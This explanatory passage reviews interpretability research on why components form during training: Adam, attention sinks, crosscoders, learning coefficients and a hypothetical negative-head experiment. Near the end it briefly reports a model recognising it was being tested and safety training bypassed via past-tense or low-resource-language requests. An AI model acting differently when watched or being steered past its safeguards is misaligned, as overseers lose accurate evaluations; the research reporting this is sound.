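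The main remaining candidate explanation was Adam, the optimiser. Adam divides the step for each weight by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. Suppose the loss falls fastest in the direction of a single weight. In its first step, Adam moves that weight by the learning rate η. If we describe the same network in coordinates rotated by 45°, the slope is split equally between two weights. Adam moves each of them by η, so the total distance is 1.41η. Plain gradient descent would move the same distance in the same direction either way. Adam therefore treats the dimensions in which the computer stores the weights differently from other directions.

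Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally, because they had identified it by ruling out other causes and could have missed one. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus later tested this explanation directly. They trained a model with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which does not favour any dimensions. The kurtosis rose to more than 100 above normal with Adam but stayed about normal throughout with gradient descent.

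Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the two runs differed in more than how the optimiser treated dimensions. The result is still hard to explain without Adam, since the architecture, the data and the final loss were the same. Caples and Neuhaus call their result conclusive. It is strong evidence about their small model, though they leave open exactly how Adam aligns features with single dimensions.

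### When several reasons hold together

Adam helps to explain why large values lie in single dimensions instead of being spread over many, while the placement of the normalisation helps to explain why they can grow into the thousands. The results about Adam are therefore compatible with those of Sun and colleagues, who removed most of the massive activations by changing the normalisation while still using a version of Adam. Elhage and colleagues had changed the kind of normalisation but not its place, which may be why the change made so little difference in their model.

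Sinks can also have several causes. They become rare when researchers stop forcing attention weights to sum to one, add a gate, or change the loss on early positions, and any one of these changes is enough. When Sun and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions in each head from 128 to 8, the share of heads with sinks also fell, from 46% to 4%, probably because small heads have too little room to separate the sink from other tokens.

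To tell rival reasons apart, researchers have to change only one factor of training at a time. A gate with a fixed setting and a gate that responds to the context make a good comparison because they differ in little else. Softmax and softpick make a worse one because replacing one with the other also changes the gradients.

Even a well-controlled change can mislead if it has no effect. Massive activations still appeared without SwiGLU because other parts of the model produced them. So SwiGLU isn't necessary for massive activations, but it is still the part that creates them in Llama 2 7B.

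## What would research need in order to answer the why-question?

Researchers can name several changes to a model's design that make attention sinks rare, but they cannot explain why one head in a given model has a sink and its neighbour does not. A full answer to the why-question would have five parts:

- *The component over time.* Researchers have to find the same component at earlier stages of training, or show what it developed from.
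- *When and under what conditions it formed.* This includes the errors that were pushing its weights at the time and the other components that already existed.
- *The factor that made the difference.* The answer must state the comparison, such as this head and its neighbour, and changing the factor must change the outcome.
- *The alternatives that lost.* Training could usually have reduced the same errors in another way, for example by weakening the heads that copy too much instead of building a head to oppose them.
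- *A prediction for a run that nobody has made yet.* Someone can always adjust an explanation to fit past runs.

He and colleagues come closest to answering the why-question, with their modular addition network. They can follow each neuron from its random start, explain why one frequency came to dominate, and predict that frequency in a new run from the neuron's starting weights, at least in the idealised version their proofs cover. Researchers can't even follow L10H7 from its random start, because OpenAI never published checkpoints from the training of GPT-2 Small.

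### Public checkpoints and repeated runs

Some developers release families of models with their training histories. One such family, Pythia, has 154 checkpoints for each model, 20 of them from before step 10,000. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B and finds that two measures of the model's internal values change abruptly between steps 256 and 512. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that induction heads start to form at about step 390, in the same interval. The two events may be connected, but Pythia has no public checkpoint between steps 256 and 512, so nobody can tell from the released models which came first.

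The gaps between checkpoints are a problem later in training too. The suppressing head that Dahiya and Blondin followed in Pythia-160M went from almost ignoring the repeated name to attending mainly to it between steps 2,000 and 3,000. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart at this stage, so observing the change would require resuming training from step 2,000 with the same data and saving the weights more often.

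Checkpoints from one run also don't show what would have happened with another seed. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by van der Wal and others that compared training runs and found that abilities usually emerge at similar stages whatever the seed, although a few runs differ substantially. Such exceptions are easy to miss, since if a component fails to form in 5% of runs, there is a 60% chance that ten runs will include no failures.

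### Following features with crosscoders

Checkpoints help only if researchers can recognise a component in all of them. An attention head keeps its number throughout training, but a feature is a direction that researchers have to find, and separate searches at two checkpoints may not find the same one. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, dealt with this by using crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that analyse several sets of internal values at once. Theirs describes each token with a single list of feature strengths, and reconstructs the internal values at every checkpoint from that list:

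feature strengths f = σ(Σₜ Eₜaₜ + b)

reconstruction at checkpoint t = Dₜf + dₜ

Here aₜ is the list of internal values at checkpoint t, and σ is a function that sets most of the strengths to zero. The crosscoder learns the tables Eₜ and Dₜ and the constants b and dₜ. Each column of Dₜ is the direction of one feature at checkpoint t.

The crosscoder's training penalises long directions for active features. At a checkpoint where a feature does not yet exist, a direction for it would add to the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training shrinks the direction almost to zero. The direction's length at each checkpoint therefore tracks the feature's growth. For example, if a feature had lengths of 0, 0, 0.4 and 1 at steps 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, it would have begun to form after step 1,000.

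Ge and colleagues applied this to the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 of the 154 checkpoints. Some features were present in the randomly initialized network and gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 and usually lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Before step 1,000, the models mainly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which.

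In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and most induction features appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits the dependence of induction heads on previous-token heads. But if the formula of Aoyama and colleagues is right, induction heads begin to form long before most induction features do. These features may be more specialised patterns that later training builds on the first heads. The answer to when induction formed therefore depends on whether researchers track heads or features.

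The crosscoder also showed components replacing one another during training. In "The teachers near the desk are", the model has to match the verb to "teachers" rather than "desk". Features for plural nouns formed first, then features for the phrase between the noun and the verb. Three of the features that helped with such phrases each contributed most to the right answer at a different point in training.

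The memory and computation a crosscoder needs grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, which limits how finely it can follow a change. Ge and colleagues also studied only Pythia. Biderman and colleagues raise a more basic concern, that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible interpretations even of a network with random weights. A feature's history is therefore evidence about training only if the feature does something in the trained model. Ge and colleagues checked this for a few tasks by ablating features, and found that a few tens were enough to disrupt or restore the model's performance.

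### Measuring how much slack a solution has

Researchers in developmental interpretability look for stages in training by studying the shape of the loss around the current weights. They use singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different settings of the weights compute the same function. The two-unit network is such a model, since any weights with s = 1 solve its task.

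The central quantity is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by counting nearby weights that are almost as good. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region around a solution in which the loss is within ε of its minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks as

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the LLC. (An extra logarithmic factor appears in some cases.) A low λ means that the solution has a lot of slack, because many changes to the weights hardly affect the loss.

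Lau and colleagues give two examples with two weights. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², then λ is 1, and halving the tolerance ε halves the volume. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, then λ is ¼, and halving the tolerance leaves 84% of the volume.

In a model without this kind of redundancy, λ is half the number of weights, so it would be 2 for the two-unit network's four weights. But near a solution of that network, the loss changes only if s does, and only one direction in weight space changes s. The volume is then proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is ½. This holds whether unit 1 supplies 99% of the slope or 1%, so we cannot tell from the LLC of the whole network which unit has the role.

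Nobody can measure the volume directly in a large network. Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by repeatedly nudging the weights at random, with a pull towards low loss and another towards the trained weights w\*, and recording how much the loss rises:

estimated λ = (n / ln n) × (average loss after nudging − loss at w\*)

Here n is the number of training examples. For the two-unit network and 10,000 examples, n / ln n is about 1,086. The average loss should rise by about 0.00046, and multiplying the two numbers gives the correct value of ½.

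The estimates were accurate in deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where theorists know the true values. Lau and colleagues then trained ResNet18, an image classifier, and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave a lower LLC and better accuracy on new images. The training loss reached zero in most of the runs, so the LLC can distinguish solutions that have the same loss.

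The true LLC of networks like ResNet18 is unknown, so researchers can only compare estimates from similar models. Barez and colleagues add that changes in the estimated LLC of transformers coincide with known stages of training, but that researchers have so far matched the two only afterwards. Nobody has yet used the LLC to predict such a change.

### Changing the data to change the outcome

Singular learning theory also offers a reason why one solution might beat another. It describes an idealised Bayesian learner, which gives each region of possible weights a probability according to how well the weights there fit the data and how much room they take up. With n examples, the learner prefers solutions with a low value of

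n × loss + λ × ln n

If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower LLC is favored by odds of about n to the power of the difference in LLC, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and a difference of ½, the odds are about 100 to 1. The two outcomes of the two-unit network have the same LLC, so this theory favors neither, and the starting weights determined which one training reached.

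In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tested the idea on small transformers that classify strings of brackets. A string is correct if its brackets nest properly, as in (()()). The training data left out strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but do not nest. So a network could classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts, and its answers on the missing strings show which rule it learned.

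Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities to decide how to change the data. In this experiment, a susceptibility estimates how a network's LLC would change if one training example counted slightly more. Examples that would nest correctly except for two extra closing brackets at the end tended to raise the LLC of networks that checked the nesting. Both rules reject such strings, so adding more of them to the data does not make either rule less accurate. If the theory is right, adding them should still push new networks towards comparing the counts.

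Wang and Murfet also chose strings with two more brackets of one kind than of the other, because these seemed likely to raise the LLC of the counting networks. They trained 100 networks on the original data and on each of two altered datasets.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the missing strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With more almost-nested strings | 0.4% |
| With more strings of almost equal counts | 49.7% |

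A network that checks the nesting gets these strings right, while one that compares the counts gets them wrong. With more almost-nested strings in the data, all 100 networks compared the counts. The other change moved the networks towards checking the nesting, as intended, but for an unexpected reason. It lowered the LLC of both kinds of network, but more for those that checked the nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method, which assumes very small changes to the data, may fail when the changes are this large. They also acknowledge that gradient descent may not always favour the same solutions as the idealised learner.

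They used susceptibilities for individual heads too. In this version, researchers nudge only one head's weights and hold the rest of the network fixed:

susceptibility = −covariance of (rise in average loss) and (loss on one token − average loss)

The covariance shows whether nudges that raise the average loss also tend to raise the loss on that token by more than average. In a two-layer model with 3 million weights, a pattern in these responses linked the induction heads and the first-layer heads they work with to tokens that complete a repeated pair.

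Wang and Murfet then retrained the model with the loss on these tokens weighted by zero, one, two or four, using four seeds for each setting. With a weight of zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of two and four, they formed earlier and became stronger. Models with a weight of one had one or two induction heads, while those with a weight of four often had three.

Chen, Luo and Pan removed the most influential samples from Pythia's data, which only slowed the heads' formation. Wang and Murfet got a larger effect by removing the strongest repetitions from the loss throughout training. Their intervention was not perfectly targeted, since it also changed how heads responded to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets.

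Other work has tested whether susceptibilities reflect real structure. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used them to group tokens in Pythia-14M and reports 510 interpretable groups, about half of which match features from sparse autoencoders. In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) examined 38,019 finite automata, whose workings they could check directly. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts or rejects it. All the machines gave the same answers on a set of test strings, but when the researchers mapped them by their susceptibilities, those that sent accepted and rejected strings through entirely separate states formed a large cluster. Susceptibilities can therefore help identify the alternatives that training might have produced, even when they behave alike on the test data.

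### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues propose three tests of whether research on training is making progress. Each is harder than the one before.

1. *Predict.* Researchers forecast a property of a model before its training ends, and ideally before it begins.
2. *Intervene.* They recognise during training that a run is heading towards an unwanted result, and redirect it.
3. *Design.* They choose the properties they want in advance and construct a training procedure that reliably produces them.

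Developers can already predict the overall loss of a large model from smaller ones, but predictions about particular behaviours are less reliable. Biderman and colleagues describe attempts to predict which training texts a model will memorise word for word. Early checkpoints of the same run were a better guide than fully trained smaller models, but neither was good enough.

For the second test, Barez and colleagues describe a loop in which developers decide beforehand what range is acceptable for some quantity, monitor it during training, intervene if it leaves that range, and check whether the intervention worked. Researchers have demonstrated the separate steps, but no published system carries out the whole loop at scale. Wang and Murfet, for example, chose their changes to the data before training began.

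Their bracket experiment nearly passes the third test in one direction, since all 100 networks learned to compare the counts. In the other direction, they could only make checking the nesting more common. Biderman and colleagues give a harder example, in which developers want an image generator to show women in each profession as often as women actually work in it. Matching those proportions in the training data is not enough, and no known training method produces the desired result.

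Biderman and colleagues regard these three abilities as necessary but not sufficient for understanding why training produces a component. They point out that someone could find a successful training procedure by trying enough settings, without knowing why it worked.

A prediction can also succeed when the explanation behind it is wrong, as happened with the strings of almost equal counts. Wang and Murfet discovered this because they had predicted the change in the LLC as well as the final behaviour. Predicting the intermediate steps is therefore a stricter test of an explanation than predicting the result alone.

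### An experiment on negative heads

The design below is this reference's own illustration of how to compare the three theories of negative heads, and all its results are invented. It uses models the size of GPT-2 Small and varies whether the embeddings are tied and whether early heads can copy. Researchers would train ten models with different seeds in each of the four conditions, running each model for 10 billion tokens. That should be long enough, because copy suppression in Pythia appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion.

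To block copying, researchers would remove the part of each head's output that raises the logit of any token the head attends to, for every head in the first ten layers. The heads could still pass on other information. To check for general damage, researchers would also train some models in which they remove an equally large part of the output in a random direction.

At each checkpoint, the researchers would score every head in the last two layers by the percentage of the vocabulary it suppresses. A token counts as suppressed if the head, when attending to it, lowers its logit more than almost any other token's. They would then compare the highest-scoring head in each model.

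| Condition | If naive copying is the reason | If tied embeddings are the reason | If overconfidence is the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied, copying allowed | Strong suppression | Strong suppression | Strong suppression |
| Untied, copying allowed | Strong suppression | Weak or none | Strong suppression, if extreme wrong predictions remain |
| Tied, copying blocked | Weak or none | Strong suppression | Strong only if extreme wrong predictions remain |
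| Untied, copying blocked | Weak or none | Weak or none | Strong only if extreme wrong predictions remain |

The final column has conditions because copying may cause much of the overconfidence. To separate the overconfidence theory from the naive-copying theory, the researchers could use the test McDougall and colleagues proposed and check how confident the model was in wrong tokens where the forming head helped most. Probabilities of 99% would support overconfidence, while copied words with probabilities of only a few per cent would support naive copying.

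Suppose the average scores in the four conditions, from top to bottom, are 80, 50, 40 and 10. Tying the embeddings then adds 30 points whether or not early heads can copy, and early copying adds 40 points whether or not the embeddings are tied, so the two factors contribute separately. If the scores are instead 80, 10, 10 and 10, strong suppression needs both factors, and it makes no sense to ask what share each one caused.

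The number of seeds limits which patterns the researchers could detect. With ten seeds per condition, if scores within a condition have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the difference between the two effects of tying is 15 × √(4/10), or about 9.5 points. The researchers would easily detect the second pattern, where the difference is 70 points, but could miss a difference of 10.

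Untying the embeddings also makes the model larger. GPT-2 Small has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, so a second table adds 38.6 million weights to the model's roughly 124 million. To check whether the extra weights matter, researchers could keep a single table but apply a fixed random rotation to each vector before using it to score the next token. This adds no learned weights. The dot product of a token's vector with its rotated copy would typically be about 4% as large as its dot product with itself, which would remove most of the bias towards immediate repetition.

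Blocking could also fail, because the neurons or the last two layers might learn to copy instead. So the researchers would have to measure how strongly the whole model favours repeated words, rather than assume that their clamp had stopped the copying.

A further condition could test timing by blocking copying for only the first 5 billion tokens. If the naive-copying theory is right, suppression should appear after that point, because there would be nothing to suppress before then. If it appears at the usual time, something else must have started it. Dahiya and Blondin could not settle this from the order of events in ordinary training.

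Even a clear result would not explain why one head took on the role and its neighbour did not. To find out, researchers would need to repeat training runs with the same data order but swap the starting weights of two heads in the same layer.

### What makes this harder in larger models

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. A graphics processor that performs 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about ten hours for each model in this experiment, or 17 days for the 40 main runs. If the models had 7 billion weights, the same 40 short runs would take more than two and a half years. A single full run of Pythia-6.9B, on about 300 billion tokens, would take about two years.

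Measuring susceptibilities can take more compute than training the model. Wang and Murfet count compute in forward passes, each of which processes one sample. Training their small language model took about 15 million forward passes, while measuring enough susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 7.7 billion, roughly 500 times as many. They expect this ratio to fall as models grow, because the compute needed to train a model well grows with the square of its size, while the compute needed to measure susceptibilities at one checkpoint grows only in proportion to its size. They have not yet shown that their interventions work in larger models.

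Outside researchers usually have neither the checkpoints nor the training data for the most capable models, and published weights do not replace them. Barez and colleagues mention OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which are much harder to fine-tune than comparable open models. Other researchers can measure this resistance but cannot trace it to its cause, because OpenAI has not fully disclosed how it trained the models.

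The effect of one part of the training data is also difficult to isolate. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which adding one person's details to the training data made a model about 7.5 times as likely to memorise other people's details. An experiment that removes some text may therefore also change what the model learns from the rest.

Modern models go through several stages of training, each with its own data and objective. A head might form while a model learns to predict web text and later keep its role because it helps the model follow instructions. The order of the stages can matter too. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that learning one task before another may lead a model to put the two in separable circuits.

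Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because the model learns from rewards for text it generates. If researchers change one component early in this stage, the model writes different text and so trains on different data. They could train it on another model's text instead, but that would be a different kind of training.

Following the component over time, the first part of a full answer, is also harder when several components share a role or pass it on, as heads in Pythia-160M did. Researchers therefore need to follow the computation as well as each head. Components can be similarly hard to match between training runs. When Wang and Murfet's re-weighted models formed three induction heads instead of one, none of the three was clearly the counterpart of the single head in an ordinary model.

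## Is the why-question always harder, and is it worth answering?

The strongest objection to the claim that why-questions are harder than how-questions is that researchers understand the programs that train networks much better than they understand the trained networks. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand such code in courses. After training, the network stores what it has learned in millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog.

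### A short program and millions of weights

Lillicrap and Kording base their argument on compression. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go well, because however many rules a player knows, the remaining ones still matter. Recognising objects is more like Go, since the world is full of facts that do not follow from other facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. A network that uses such facts has to store them, so its weights probably have no short description. The architecture, loss and learning rule contain none of these facts, so they fit on a few screens.

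If this is right, a component's role might be very hard to describe while the reason for it is simple: gradient descent on this data lowered this loss.

But the program is short only because it leaves out the data. Pythia-6.9B was trained on about 300 billion tokens. At two bytes per token, that text takes up about 600 gigabytes, and the model's weights about 14. Even if compression shrank the text to a fifth of its size and didn't shrink the weights at all, the full recipe would be more than eight times as long as the network it produces. Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody can communicate the data in any straightforward way, but think the rest of the recipe still provides real understanding.

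Training by gradient descent on a dataset does provide an explanation, but not of individual components. The French neuron, L10H7 and a neuron that does nothing all came from such training, so it cannot explain how they differ. In the two-unit network, the data, loss and learning rule determine that the slope will end at 1, but not which unit will supply most of it.

If we added the data and the seed, anyone could run the program again and get the same network. This would reproduce L10H7 without explaining it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the file it compresses, so a short description isn't automatically an explanation. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) raises a similar problem. Researchers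 may know every connection in an artificial network, the rule that trained it and all its training data, and still have to ask what it would mean to understand the network.

Lillicrap and Kording are more convincing about what each kind of knowledge is good for. Someone who has only the architecture and weights can do little beyond the task the network already performs, but knowing how to train the network would let them change the training and build something else.

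### Causes that are easier to find than mechanisms

Sometimes researchers find the cause in training before they understand the mechanism. Biderman and colleagues describe experiments by Huang and others on language models that repeat passages from their training data word for word. The models truly memorised a passage only if it recurred in the data, so it is fairly clear that repetition is one cause. The mechanism is less clear, because the researchers could not trace the memorised passages to specific weights. More than half of the interventions that made a model produce memorised text worked through parts that it uses for language in general, so there may be no "memory component" to explain.

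Similarly, Caples and Neuhaus could trace the outlier dimensions in the residual stream to Adam without knowing what those dimensions contribute to the model's output.

In both cases, researchers asked which factor made the difference, and they could find out by changing that factor and training again, without looking inside the network. This works less well for questions about a particular component or how it formed, since researchers then have to identify the component and follow it through training. Even these questions can be manageable in a small enough network, as modular addition shows.

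### Explaining a role by the task

Lillicrap and Kording suggest that neuroscientists who measure a response in the brain should ask which objective, architecture and learning process would have produced it. In *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023) describe a way to do this. Researchers train networks to perform a human task well and see whether the networks develop a characteristic found in people who do it. If they do, and networks trained on other tasks do not, the characteristic probably results from being good at that task, which is an explanation by optimality.

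One example is the Thatcher effect. A photograph of a face looks grotesque when the eyes and mouth are turned upside down, but people hardly notice the change when the whole photograph is upside down. *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks* (2024) compared nine networks trained on objects, scenes or faces, and found that training on faces was enough to produce this effect, but training on objects or scenes was not. The networks tended to confuse mirror images whatever they were trained on. Faces in the training data may therefore explain the Thatcher effect, but mirror confusion needs an explanation that applies to all these networks.

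Explanations of this kind can lead to impressive predictions. Biderman and colleagues recall that in 1862 Darwin saw an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the end of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long. He reasoned that an insect with a proboscis long enough to reach the nectar must pollinate it. More than four decades later, naturalists found the insect, a moth. Darwin did not have to know how the moth had evolved to predict that it existed. Similarly, Ran-Milo's proof lets us predict an attention sink in any softmax model that does his task well enough, without knowing anything about how the model was trained.

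But Darwin could not have learned from the orchid which of the island's moths had the long proboscis or what its ancestors looked like. Similarly, we can't learn from an explanation by optimality which neurons in a network produce the Thatcher effect or what those neurons did earlier in training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as a search for continuous chains of causes, and contrast such explanations with those that appeal to a purpose, such as saying that the heart is for pumping blood. Like an appeal to purpose, an explanation by optimality lacks such a chain of causes unless someone also explains how training reached the good solution.

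A network that starts with objects and one that starts with faces might also end up with the same characteristic for different reasons. *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024) took networks trained only on objects and trained them further on faces, either to tell faces from objects or to recognise 1,000 individuals. These networks showed the face inversion effect, which in people makes upside-down faces unusually hard to recognise. The inversion effect is different from the Thatcher effect, so the two results do not conflict.

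A more serious problem is that networks can reliably develop something suboptimal. Image classifiers, for example, develop class-selective neurons but hardly need them. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that preventing this selectivity during training can improve performance. To show that a role exists because the task requires it, researchers also have to show that networks without it do worse.

### The case against studying training

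Experiments on training cost far more than experiments on a finished network, so their answers have to be worth the expense. Biderman and colleagues respond to four views according to which the answers may not be worth it.

Many people think engineering is enough. Developers try things, measure the results and fix what goes wrong, and their models keep improving. Even Simon and colleagues, who want a theory of training, concede that theory plays little part in everyday practice and that shared benchmarks account for much of the last decade's progress. Developers did not need to know why L10H7 formed to build better models than GPT-2 Small.

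Biderman and colleagues reply that progress of this kind is fragile, because developers who don't know why a fix works can't tell whether it will work in the next model. They give two examples of fixes that didn't address the cause. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. When Google Photos classified Black people as apes, Google tried for years to correct the problem and eventually stopped the software from recognizing primates at all.

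These are embarrassing cases, but they don't show that a study of training would have produced a better remedy. Neither involves a known component. Simon and colleagues give a better example of theory saving work, a rule for adjusting the learning rate and the size of the random starting weights as a network becomes wider. With this rule, the best learning rate for a narrow network is nearly the best for a wide one, so developers can do most of their experiments on the narrow network, which takes less compute to train. This is a benefit of understanding training, although it comes from a theory about the whole network, not from knowing why any component formed.

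Another view is that networks are too complex to understand. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, writes that Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. This doubt is about finished networks, so it is at least as much of a problem for the how-question as for the why-question. Lillicrap and Kording share the doubt and take it as a reason to study training instead.

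Biderman and colleagues answer that a theory can be useful without being complete, as in thermodynamics and genetics, which describe highly random processes statistically. That is a good defence of theories about training in general, but a statistical theory is simple because it leaves out individual cases. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to describe mostly coarse averages, and remark that a map as detailed as the world would be as large as the world and of little use.

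Lillicrap and Kording also doubt that brains are enough like gases for the comparison with physics to work. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and have short memories, while each brain cell may be unique and keep traces of the animal's whole life. Neurons in one layer of a network are in between, since they are interchangeable before training but not afterwards. A statistical theory of the modular addition network might predict that about 47 neurons will end up with each frequency without predicting which ones. It would then answer the why-question for the group but not for each neuron, and for many purposes that would be enough.

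A third group would hand the research to AI systems, which could propose hypotheses, run experiments and find patterns that no human can follow. If they find a training method that reliably produces better models, it is not obvious why anyone needs to understand it. Biderman and colleagues object that this confuses optimisation with understanding, because developers would get new models faster without getting any better at predicting how those models fail.

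The objection is much weaker if the AI systems look for explanations that people can check. Chen, Luo and Pan already used a language model in this way in their work on induction heads. An AI system could also run the experiment on negative heads and report the scores. This would save the researchers time, but the 40 training runs would take just as much computing.

The last view is that safety work cannot wait for a theory, because companies are deploying models now and fixes applied after training may prevent harm in the meantime. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that his team has moved away from complete reverse-engineering towards work it can test on today's models. He cites Anthropic's research on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise when someone was testing it. Simple steering, or pushing the model's activations in a chosen direction, worked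 better than complicated methods. The team's written account, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommends starting with the simplest methods, including prompting the model, and designing new ones only after these have failed.

Biderman and colleagues agree that short-term fixes are often necessary, but they object that the same failures keep returning. They cite research showing that people can get around safety training by putting a request in the past tense or in a language with little training data, and that further training on harmless examples can weaken that safety training. They want research on training to supplement the fixes and eventually prevent some of the failures.

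So the two sides disagree mainly about how to divide researchers and computing time. Nanda criticises the goal of completely reverse-engineering models, not the study of training. His team judges projects by whether they help with a concrete safety-related task, a standard that could favour either kind of work. A study of training would meet it by enabling developers to prevent a harmful component. That is still only a hope, because the studies that best explain why components form have mostly used small networks and components that nobody considers dangerous.

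### What a developer loses by knowing only the mechanism

A developer with one finished model may lose very little by not knowing why a component formed, because knowing what L10H7 does is enough to weaken or monitor it. The developer loses more with the next model, whose components have to form again from new random weights.

A developer can be right about how Llama 2 7B produces its massive activations and still choose a less effective way to keep them out of the next model. Having traced them to a block of SwiGLU neurons, the developer would naturally leave SwiGLU out. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, this left much larger activations than the best change to the normalisation did.

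Class-selective neurons are probably the best documented case. According to Biderman and colleagues, researchers once had high hopes that these neurons would help them interpret networks, since a neuron that responds only to cats is easy to understand. A developer who knew only this might try to make a network's neurons more selective, which would probably make the network worse.

A developer who wanted fewer of these neurons would also have to know something about how they developed during training. The penalty used by Ranadive and colleagues did its damage in the first epoch, and no experiment on the finished neurons could have revealed that they should be left alone then.

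Common sense about training can be just as misleading. As a student, Saphra had trouble training networks on informal text from social media. A natural solution is to train on more orderly writing first, such as Wall Street Journal articles. But she told Quanta Magazine that an easy task early in training turns out to be "poison" at larger scales, because the model settles on simple solutions and may then just memorise the exceptions.

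One clear advantage of preventing a component from forming, rather than removing it afterwards, is that the rest of the network can develop without it. Ablation takes away something that other parts may have come to depend on. But prevention is riskier. If an edit to a finished model does harm, the developer can easily restore the old weights, whereas a developer who changes the training because of a mistaken theory may not discover the mistake until the new model is finished.
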